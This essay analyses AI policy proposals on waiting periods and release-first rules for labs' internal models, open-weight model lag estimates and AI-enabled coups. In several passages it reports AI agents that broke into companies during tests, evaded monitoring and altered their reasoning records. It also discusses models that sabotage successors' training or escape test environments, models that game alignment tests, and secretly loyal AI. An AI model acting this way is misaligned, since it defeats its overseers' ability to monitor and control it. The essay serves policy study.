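Outside evaluators work at Anthropic by invitation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic used similar rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and publish its main conclusions, but readers had to trust its reading of the evidence they couldn't see.

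In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR is too close to the people it inspects. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Amodei's comparison with banks fails for now, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

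A law requiring every frontier lab to admit evaluators would solve part of this problem. It would also have to specify who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish. Conflicts of interest are harder to remove, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked at a lab or alongside people who have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as requirements, and would exclude Anthropic shareholders. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

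### What reports give away

A useful report can also help a competitor. If a lab reveals that its internal models belong to a new family, rivals learn about a training run long before any launch. Figures on computing power can show which research the lab is prioritising. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a large shift towards internal research could push rivals to speed up their own. Details about safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them.

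They would deal with most of this by publishing general summaries, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. This is reasonable, but each step moves information from the public to a small group. Anthropic gave the same reason for its redactions in METR's study, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence that best shows how fast a lab is moving would often also help its rivals catch up, so the public version of a report may have the least detail on what people most want to know.

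A lab that must publish whatever it finds may also avoid investigating its own practices too closely. Confidential reviews reduce this danger, though a lab may still not want a regulator to see that its safeguards are poor.

### Whether the wait is long enough

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks the plan as a whole is much too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by an estimated two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only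 two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model behind these figures slightly underestimates that effect.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

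All of these figures depend on one model with very uncertain inputs, so the agreement between the two posts is weak confirmation. By these estimates, the waiting period Amodei proposed would provide less than half a year for safety work, well short of the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. An agency could lengthen the wait, and the rest of the plan might add more time.

Lifland would instead limit the computing power that labs may spend on AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain levels of capability before safety has caught up. Counting chips is easier than deciding whether a model is safe, and Lifland expects constant disputes over such decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because he trusts the companies even less than the government to weigh their profits against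 risks to the public.

They disagree more fundamentally about China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He would protect the American lead with controls on chip exports, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better security for model weights. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. It therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Mowshowitz also considers the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry badly inadequate.

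### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks the plan goes too far and called it obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large labs can spread the cost of assessments and inspectors over a single family of models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks said this would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

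In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Sacks predicted that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. But he also accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, which Amodei's principles target. A threshold that rose over time would meet much of his objection. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Covering those models would make Sacks's point about costs much stronger.

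Sacks would instead hold companies liable for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants liability as well as regulation. He says that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to capture its regulator would be more likely to ask for the opposite. Liability works poorly for the worst risks, because a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it.

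In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes regulation but objects to Amodei's role in designing it. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how to slow it down. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, which is a good reason for legislators to take ideas from him but write the thresholds and inspection rules themselves. Congress had passed no law setting such rules by early December.

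### People outside still don't have the model

Even perfect inspection would leave the model inside the lab. A medical researcher could read a summary of what it can do but would still have to work with an older model. Early warning has some value, since a hospital that knows what kind of cyberattack is coming can prepare for it, but the lab would keep the benefits of using the model.

The waiting period might encourage earlier releases. A lab that finishes a model on 1 March but can't use it for AI research until 30 April gives up less by selling it in March. But serving customers would still take chips away from research with the older model, and a company worried about copying or misuse might wait anyway. The government's power to block a release could also keep a useful model inside the company for longer. If the government blocked only the public release, the lab's researchers could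 still start using the model on 30 April.

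## The case for forbidding internal use before public release

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, proposed a release-first rule on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei published his plan for a waiting period. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he supports the wait but wants the public to have the model during that period. Under his rule, which would apply to the whole industry, no lab could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days.

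Under Patel's proposal, the waiting period would start when a model launches rather than when its training ends, so a lab could never use a model it hadn't launched to build the next one.

### What Patel and Brinton would allow

Patel wouldn't require labs to release every model, or to release any model immediately after training. Labs could take time to make a model honest and helpful, and to build safeguards against users who seek help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The public version could also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that a foreign competitor couldn't use it to build a better model while the American lab was still waiting. Staff could use a version with looser safeguards, as long as the public had the safeguarded version. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public.

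This rule would have made a large difference in 2026. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely in late February, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. If Fable 5 counts as the public counterpart, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview for AI research until 7 September, more than six months after its staff began using it widely. The US government also had Fable 5 withdrawn for a time in June, so a law would have to specify whether time off the market counts toward the waiting period.

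Jacob Brinton had proposed a simpler rule on 24 November in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026). Labs could use only publicly released models for internal research and development, but they could start on launch day. Having no waiting period makes the rule easier to enforce, because launches are public, but users would have no time to discover problems before the lab started building on the model. Brinton thinks the labs would keep most of their revenue and the United States would keep its lead over China. He concedes that the rule would not slow AI progress enough on its own.

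### How the rule would change a four-month cycle

Suppose a lab needs three months to train a model and one month to test it. It starts training Model A on 1 January, finishes on 1 April and releases it on 1 May. It then builds Model B from 1 May to 1 September, which is 123 days. The table shows how many of those days Model A could help. The last column assumes that Model A's safeguards take an extra month, which delays its release to 1 June without changing Model B's schedule.

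| Rule | First day Model A may help | Days of help | Days of help if release slips to 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 April | 123 | 123 |
| Amodei, 60-day wait | 31 May | 93 | 93 |
| Amodei, 90-day wait | 30 June | 63 | 63 |
| Brinton | 1 May | 123 | 92 |
| Patel | 30 July | 33 | 2 |

Under Patel's rule, the lab could still start Model B on 1 May, using Model A's predecessor until 30 July. Launches might stay only a little more than four months apart, with the lab getting less help from each model in building the next. If the lab waited to start Model B until it could use Model A, its cycle would grow to about seven months.

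If AI shortened the whole cycle to two months, the rule would have a stronger effect, because the lab would finish Model B before Model A's 90 days ended. Model A could then help only with later models.

If its safeguards are delayed by a month, a lab loses about a month of research help under Patel's or Brinton's rule, but none under Amodei's. Patel's and Brinton's rules would therefore give a lab a reason to work harder on its safeguards, but also to declare them finished too early.

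The effect on the arrival of superintelligence is harder to estimate. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. In the example above, Patel's rule delays the use of Model A by 120 days, which is twice as long. Doubling Gould and Bostock's estimate gives a little over eight months, which is probably too high, because in their simulation the delay grows more slowly than the wait. Even that would be less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

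If slowing AI down were the only aim, other rules might do as well. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and a co-author rate limits on research computing power, which Lifland favours, as about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The case for a release-first rule therefore depends on what public release adds beyond slowing AI down.

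### The subset argument

Patel was replying to the view, which Mills had reported among lab employees, that the best internal models are too dangerous ever to release. He answers that if a lab can't trust its safeguards with the public, it certainly can't trust them in recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

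1. Using a model to build its successor is riskier than letting the public use it.
2. The safety problems a lab must solve before public use are a subset of those it must solve before the model builds its successor.
3. A model that is unfit for public use is therefore unfit to build its successor.

Patel supports the claim about risk by pointing out that the successor will be able to do everything the current model can, and more. A model with bad aims could corrupt the successor's training data, or leave hidden weaknesses in the test environments so that the successor could escape. His example for the subset claim is monitoring. If a lab's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he doubts they would catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next training run.

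AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, gives a simpler version of the argument, that a company should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one. This version doesn't need the subset claim, but it assumes that the same precautions work against both risks. A hospital can reasonably let staff work with radioactive material in a locked treatment room while keeping it out of the waiting room, because the two rooms hold different people and have different protections.

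Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a model should be *fit* for release before it builds a successor. A lab could have an inspector certify that the model's safeguards were good enough for the public, and then keep the model to itself. Patel needs the other benefits he claims for the rule to justify requiring an actual release and 90 days of public use.

### Whether a model can be safe inside and unsafe outside

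The subset claim is too strong as stated. The public includes people who are determined to cause harm and who can keep trying new prompts until one works. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) cites a September report from Anthropic on people who repeatedly got past its safeguards and attempted, often successfully, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and other abuses. Employees are far fewer, the lab knows who they are, and hardly any of them want to cause such harm. A lab must make a model resist jailbreaks before selling it, but needs that protection much less when a vetted engineer asks for faster training code.

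A model could therefore be too dangerous to release publicly but acceptable to use inside a well-monitored lab, which is roughly how Anthropic saw Mythos Preview in April.

Patel's supporters can reply that keeping outsiders away from a model doesn't help much if the model itself is the attacker, and that labs have often monitored their models badly. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide their actions by changing the records of their reasoning.

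These incidents are good evidence that labs overestimate their control, but weaker evidence for a release-first rule, because they happened during testing, and Patel would still let labs test models before release. Compulsory monitoring inside the lab would address such incidents more directly.

The subset claim is much stronger for problems of control than for misuse. If a model deceives its developers or breaks out of its test environment, the lab should neither sell it nor let it build a successor. If the only worry is that criminals would exploit an obedient model, the lab may have a good reason to use it only internally. Patel's conditions make such cases rarer, since the public version can block dangerous requests about biology or hacking, but some remain. In November, Anthropic paused the release of models over the risk of misuse. Patel's rule would have barred it from using them to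 build successors, even if its own staff posed no danger.

### What public release might add

Patel claims that forbidding internal use before public release would improve alignment, make the public and governments aware of what is happening, reduce the concentration of power, and weaken the race between labs.

Releasing a model to the public first could improve alignment because a large and varied public will try things that a test team would never think of, and their complaints would reach the lab before it could build on the model. Alan Chan, also of GovAI, told reporters that the tests labs publish before a launch may not have represented how the labs actually used their models, according to Gioino. Wide use would fill some of that gap. But Patel would also let the public version refuse frontier AI research, so 90 days of customers' work on spreadsheets and software would provide little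 evidence about how the model behaves when it designs a training run.

AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay convincing but doubts that a trouble-free public period would show much about whether a model is safe for this work. More generally, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment tests. Serious incidents during the 90 days would be a clear warning, but a lack of incidents could mean either that the model is safe or that it has had no good opportunity to misbehave.

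The case for public awareness is easier to make. If AI is about to improve itself very quickly, Brinton writes, "I at least hope we can witness it." Legislators and citizens could try the current models themselves instead of relying on leaks, and prepare for problems while they are still small. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate in Asterisk, Cotra's opponent argued that society can build up an "immune system" by meeting weak versions of a danger before strong ones. Cotra questioned whether defenders would keep up with attackers as both got better AI. The slow repair of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software supports her doubt.

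The rule would also stop a lab from using a secret model to build a stronger one and so pulling further ahead of everyone else. But it covers only AI development. A company could still use an unreleased model to trade shares, plan a lobbying campaign or design products, and it would still have far more computing power than its customers. A related proposal, in *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, would open labs' internal models to their rivals and possibly to trusted investigators such as METR. Safety teams at other companies might then find faults that the developer had missed. This would avoid giving criminals access to the model, but the public would still have to wait for it.

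The rule would make leading the race less valuable, because a lab that trained the best model couldn't use it to help build the next one until customers had used it for three months. Preparing a launch also takes work, such as legal checks and training the model further to make slides or videos, that a lab could otherwise put into research. Patel regards this delay as good for humanity. However, labs could start racing to launch first, since the earliest release also starts its 90 days earliest. Amodei proposes an independent safety test before every launch, which would make it harder to save time by skimping on safety.

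### Proving that staff didn't use the model

An enforcer would need to know which models a lab has and what its staff do with them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to track the models. As training proceeds, the lab would send an auditor a hash of each saved version it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so the lab could not later substitute a different version without the auditor noticing. Staff could use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. This period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

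The hash shows that a lab had a particular model by a particular date. To learn how staff used it, an inspector would need the records of internal use. Under annawang's proposal, inspection is fairly simple because any use other than safety testing breaks the rule. Patel's would allow a new model to fix the company's billing software but not to improve its training software. An inspector would then have to decide which of thousands of small tasks contributed to the model's successor, including advice that an engineer read and later used.

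A successor is also hard to define. Under annawang's proposal, further training of a model's own weights doesn't count as internal use, since otherwise the lab could never finish training it. If Patel's rule made the same exception, a lab might keep improving one model for a year and never admit to having built a new one. To address this, annawang's proposal applies the rule to a model family once any saved version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A lab that wrongly claimed to be exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the lab use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

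### When the public gets a weaker version

A lab that wanted to do the minimum to comply could launch a model with very strict filters, a high price and low usage limits, then wait 90 days. *Model access for third parties* treats safeguards that apply to outsiders but not to staff as a source of unequal access, though a less severe one than long delays or never releasing a model. Patel accepts some inequality of this kind, as his example of Mythos and Fable shows. A law would have to limit it, perhaps by requiring that both versions use the same underlying model and that only a small share of requests go to an older one.

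Patel's exception for AI research creates a more lasting inequality. After 90 days, the lab could use the model to design its successor, while the model would still refuse to help a university group with similar work. The rule would leave the gap open in the field where he thinks it matters most. Giving vetted researchers a version without those refusals would help, as long as someone other than the lab decided who qualified.

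### Foreign rivals and labs that ignore the rule

Releasing a model to the public lets foreign companies use it and try to copy it. They can collect its answers and train their own models on them, a method called distillation. A public version that refuses to do AI research is less useful to them, but they can still copy its skill at ordinary programming, which is also useful for building AI.

Keeping the model secret may protect it less than the labs hope. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that labs should pause progress on their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligent system while they were building it. A thief would get the complete model and could remove its safeguards, whereas a customer gets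 only its answers. A lab that spies have already entered therefore gives up less by releasing a model than a lab with excellent security does.

An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese lab, which could immediately use its newest model to develop the next one. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead is six months and the rule keeps each new model out of research for four months, including a month of testing, the best model American researchers may use is still about two months ahead of the newest Chinese one. Brinton expects his own rule to preserve the lead, and *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* argues that even a rule for American labs alone would slow the race.

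Two months is a small margin, and it would shrink if the rule slowed American labs but not Chinese ones. Legislators could let an agency shorten the wait when foreign models came too close to American ones. The agency would then have to measure the lead, partly with evidence from American labs that wanted a shorter wait.

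## The case that competition keeps the gap small

Some people doubt that a release-first rule is needed, because competition already pushes labs to release. A lab that holds back a better model gives its rivals time to launch one of their own and take its customers. As long as several labs have similarly capable models, none of them can delay a release for long, so the public gets new models soon after the labs do.

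### Why waiting is expensive

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that competition had shortened the time between training and release by spring 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished pre-training the model, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. It was far ahead in those years and lost little by waiting. Its lead later shrank so much that it probably couldn't delay a release by seven months again. Buck guesses that working inside a frontier lab would now help a well-connected safety researcher about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

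This is an informed impression based on a few cases and conversations with lab employees. Buck and Anders acknowledge Mythos Preview as a partial exception, since Anthropic soon published its test results but didn't release the model.

Customers add to the pressure because many can switch easily. A company whose software uses one lab's model can often move to another's with modest changes. The alternatives have also improved. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, judged that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. If free models are good enough for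 most work, a lab can charge a high price only for something clearly better.

*AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October. Once listed, the company would have to explain lost customers to its shareholders. Pressure from investors and competitors is already one reason Anthropic waits only 14 days before using a new model for AI research.

Rivals can also catch up because ideas spread between companies. Buck and Anders doubt that the labs have many important technical secrets, since open-weight developers come fairly close to matching them with less computing power and worse data. Buck often hears good gossip about one lab from friends at another.

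### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average in early 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The delay for each day is the time since that date.

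The estimated delay depends heavily on the word "significantly." Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the older one in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring an outright higher score would make the average delay six months.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April, shows how the two tests differ. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November. Under the strict test, it was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely, so the two models could count as equal under the looser test, which would give a shorter delay.

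A rival analysis on the forum LessWrong used 17 separate benchmarks instead of an index. It measured the time from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model did. The delay was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It had been shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since.

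The two estimates probably differ because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to published tests. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason. The longer estimate is probably a better guide to the gap on unfamiliar work, but it is also uncertain, because several of the private benchmarks were only partly private and the companies that hosted the open models for testing may have run them slightly badly.

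Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, provides later figures, up to 3 December. They use a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and count the days between the first public closed model to reach a score and the first day anyone could download an open-weight model that matched it:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Delay at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
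| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

The delay for open-weight models is shortest when a new one is released, and it grows until a better one appears. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so the delay had reached 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 had also raised the top score to 368, compared with Kimi's 337. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes this pattern as a gap that "resets every release cycle".

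Extending a trend from such data is risky. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) projected, by extending a trend line, that the shrinking delay on Artificial Analysis's main index would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average delay across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count still put the best open-weight model about three months behind.

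### Chinese models and cyberattacks

Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest gap came before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is largely another measure of the delay for open-weight models. The average is longer than the open-weight one partly because Epoch AI used a stricter test here, treating two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

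China now leads in open-weight models. Amazon Ergo, the best American one in December, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

Cyberattacks matter especially, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be good at them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models from 2025. One of the two, GLM-5.2, performed like the best closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

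Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened again, but it does cast doubt on whether the gap has been narrowing steadily.

A short delay can also mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the general index. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested, among other things, whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Frontier models had improved so quickly at hacking that spring that a model a few months behind was much weaker.

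Others catch up within months, which is good news for people who worry about exclusive access but leaves people who defend computer networks only those months to prepare.

### What the same capability costs later

Competition also makes existing capabilities cheaper. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, as Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, add that the rate differs between subjects and that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. A task that costs $100 today would cost the following:

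| Rate at which the cost falls | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Average: 13-fold a year | $7.69 | $0.59 |
| Slowest estimate for games: 7-fold | $14.29 | $2.04 |
| Fastest estimate for mathematics: 19-fold | $5.26 | $0.28 |
| New capability: 75-fold at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years | about $2.70 | about $0.29 |

The last row assumes that the decline slows steadily between the two rates. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability only briefly, until competition and better technology bring the price down. That fits the view that no lab keeps an advantage for long. But their figures measure the cost of answering test questions. Real work also carries the cost of failed attempts and of people checking the results, which may fall more slowly.

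Cheap open-weight models put pressure on the labs' prices. AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model completed fewer steps.

But labs can respond by cutting their own prices. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) concludes that open models threaten the labs less than they appear to. This weakens the case that competition forces labs to release their best models, because a lab can respond to a cheap rival by releasing a cheap model of its own and keeping its strongest one for internal use.

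### Why the incentives may change

Patel thinks the gap between internal and public models will grow by default, because as AI speeds up research, the leading lab will lose more and gain less from releasing a model.

One drawback of a launch is that preparing it takes effort away from research. A month of this work does little harm when research is moving slowly, but it could lose the lab much of its lead if AI is helping to build the next model quickly.

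Patel also expects launches to carry a political risk. AI may be able to do some office jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If each launch then threatens another group of workers, a lab may fear that the public or the government will turn against it. Using the same model only for research would attract much less attention.

Labs benefit less from releasing a model because they expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more use of their current models. As evidence, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, in a passage quoted by AdamYedidia. The letter estimates that Anthropic's own staff account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and this internal use. Patel concludes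 that people should think of the labs as companies working on recursive self-improvement that happen to serve customers.

Even if the delay before release stayed the same, faster progress would make it matter more. Mozilla's report provides a way to see this, using METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore do tasks about 1.7 times as long:

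2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.7

If closed models improved twice as fast and the delay stayed at 4.4 months, they could do tasks about three times as long. The same arithmetic applies to the delay between a lab first using a model internally and releasing it publicly.

Buck and Anders agree that competition may stop keeping the gap small. If one lab pulled clearly ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, it would be under less pressure to release new models, and its internal ones could get further ahead of its products. Buck and Anders therefore disagree with Patel less about how incentives work than about how long the race will stay close.

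### Customers still pay for the chips

The main reply to Patel is that a lab needs money to buy computing power. If the leaked letter is right, customers use less than 30% of Anthropic's computing power, but their payments help fund the rest. A lab that stopped improving its products would lose some of its customer income to rivals and could then afford fewer chips for the research it cared about most.

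The releases of autumn 2026 fit this reply. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 in November, when OpenAI and Google also released new flagship models. The labs would hardly have put so much work into these launches if selling models had stopped mattering.

However, events that same autumn showed that labs can compete without giving everyone their best models. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The new model took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, which gave Google the publicity of leading the field, but Mowshowitz complained that the public couldn't use it yet. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models despite competition and its plan to sell shares.

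AI customers aren't the only source of money for chips. Google can draw on its advertising business, and investors may fund a lab because of what they think it will build later. Anthropic and OpenAI need customers today, but that constraint would weaken if investors became confident that one lab was about to win.

### A rival's product is the standard to beat

Competition rewards a lab for selling a better model than its rivals do, even if it isn't the best model the lab has. Suppose a rival launches a model that scores 172 on a capabilities index, and the lab has an internal model at 180. The lab can win customers with a version that scores 174 and keep the stronger model to itself. If the best models gain 12 points a year, the lab's staff would be using a model six months ahead of the one its customers get. The rival could be doing the same, and both companies would still appear to be competing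 fiercely.

Competition would force the release of the stronger model only if a rival's product came close to 180. The argument that competition keeps the gap small is therefore weakest when one lab has a large lead, which is also when exclusive access would matter most.

The delay estimates don't settle this, because they compare open-weight models with closed models that the public could already use. Epoch AI notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models, and Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 about six months after Fable 5 launched. But Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview, a model of about the same strength, more than three months before that launch. Someone relying on Ergo was therefore about nine months behind Anthropic's staff, who had by then moved on to newer models.

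Open-weight developers may also depend on the releases they are trying to match. Buck and Anders think these developers probably trained their models largely by distillation (training on stronger models' answers), and would be further behind if they had to rely on their own methods. If the labs stopped selling their best models, open-weight developers would have weaker models to learn from and might take longer than four months to catch up.

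## The case that exclusive access could give a few people unchecked power

So far the gap has mattered mostly for safety, or for when customers get a better product. Some researchers also worry that people with exclusive access to a very powerful model could use it to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford.

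The argument starts from the fact that rulers need other people. A president who wants to defy a court needs officials to carry out the order and perhaps soldiers to enforce it, and the plan fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, whoever controlled the systems would need much less cooperation.

The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. No such AI existed in April 2025, when Forethought published its report. Models have since become far better at hacking and mathematics, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

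### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, part of the army seizes power, whereas in an executive coup an elected leader gradually gets rid of the courts, legislators and officials who could block the leader's decisions. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest example of an executive coup. Established democracies have resisted military coups well, but he thinks they are less secure against executive coups.

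A military coup needs the support of only part of the army. Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that they have won. A tenth of the army can beat the rest this way. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army could also be enough, if those machines obeyed the plotters and the others did nothing.

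Staying in power takes wider cooperation. After one coup in Ghana, the soldiers returned the country to a more democratic government because so many people were unhappy with how they ran it. A ruler with good enough AI could replace the people who refused to work. Davidson said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could also remove one of democracy's long-term supports, because a country would no longer need a healthy and empowered population to compete with others.

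### Three risk factors

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI workers openly obey one leader. For example, a head of state might insist that military robots follow the orders of the commander-in-chief, with no clear rule for what they should do if an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty:** somebody deliberately trains an AI system to advance one person's interests and hides this from everyone else. If that system then helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
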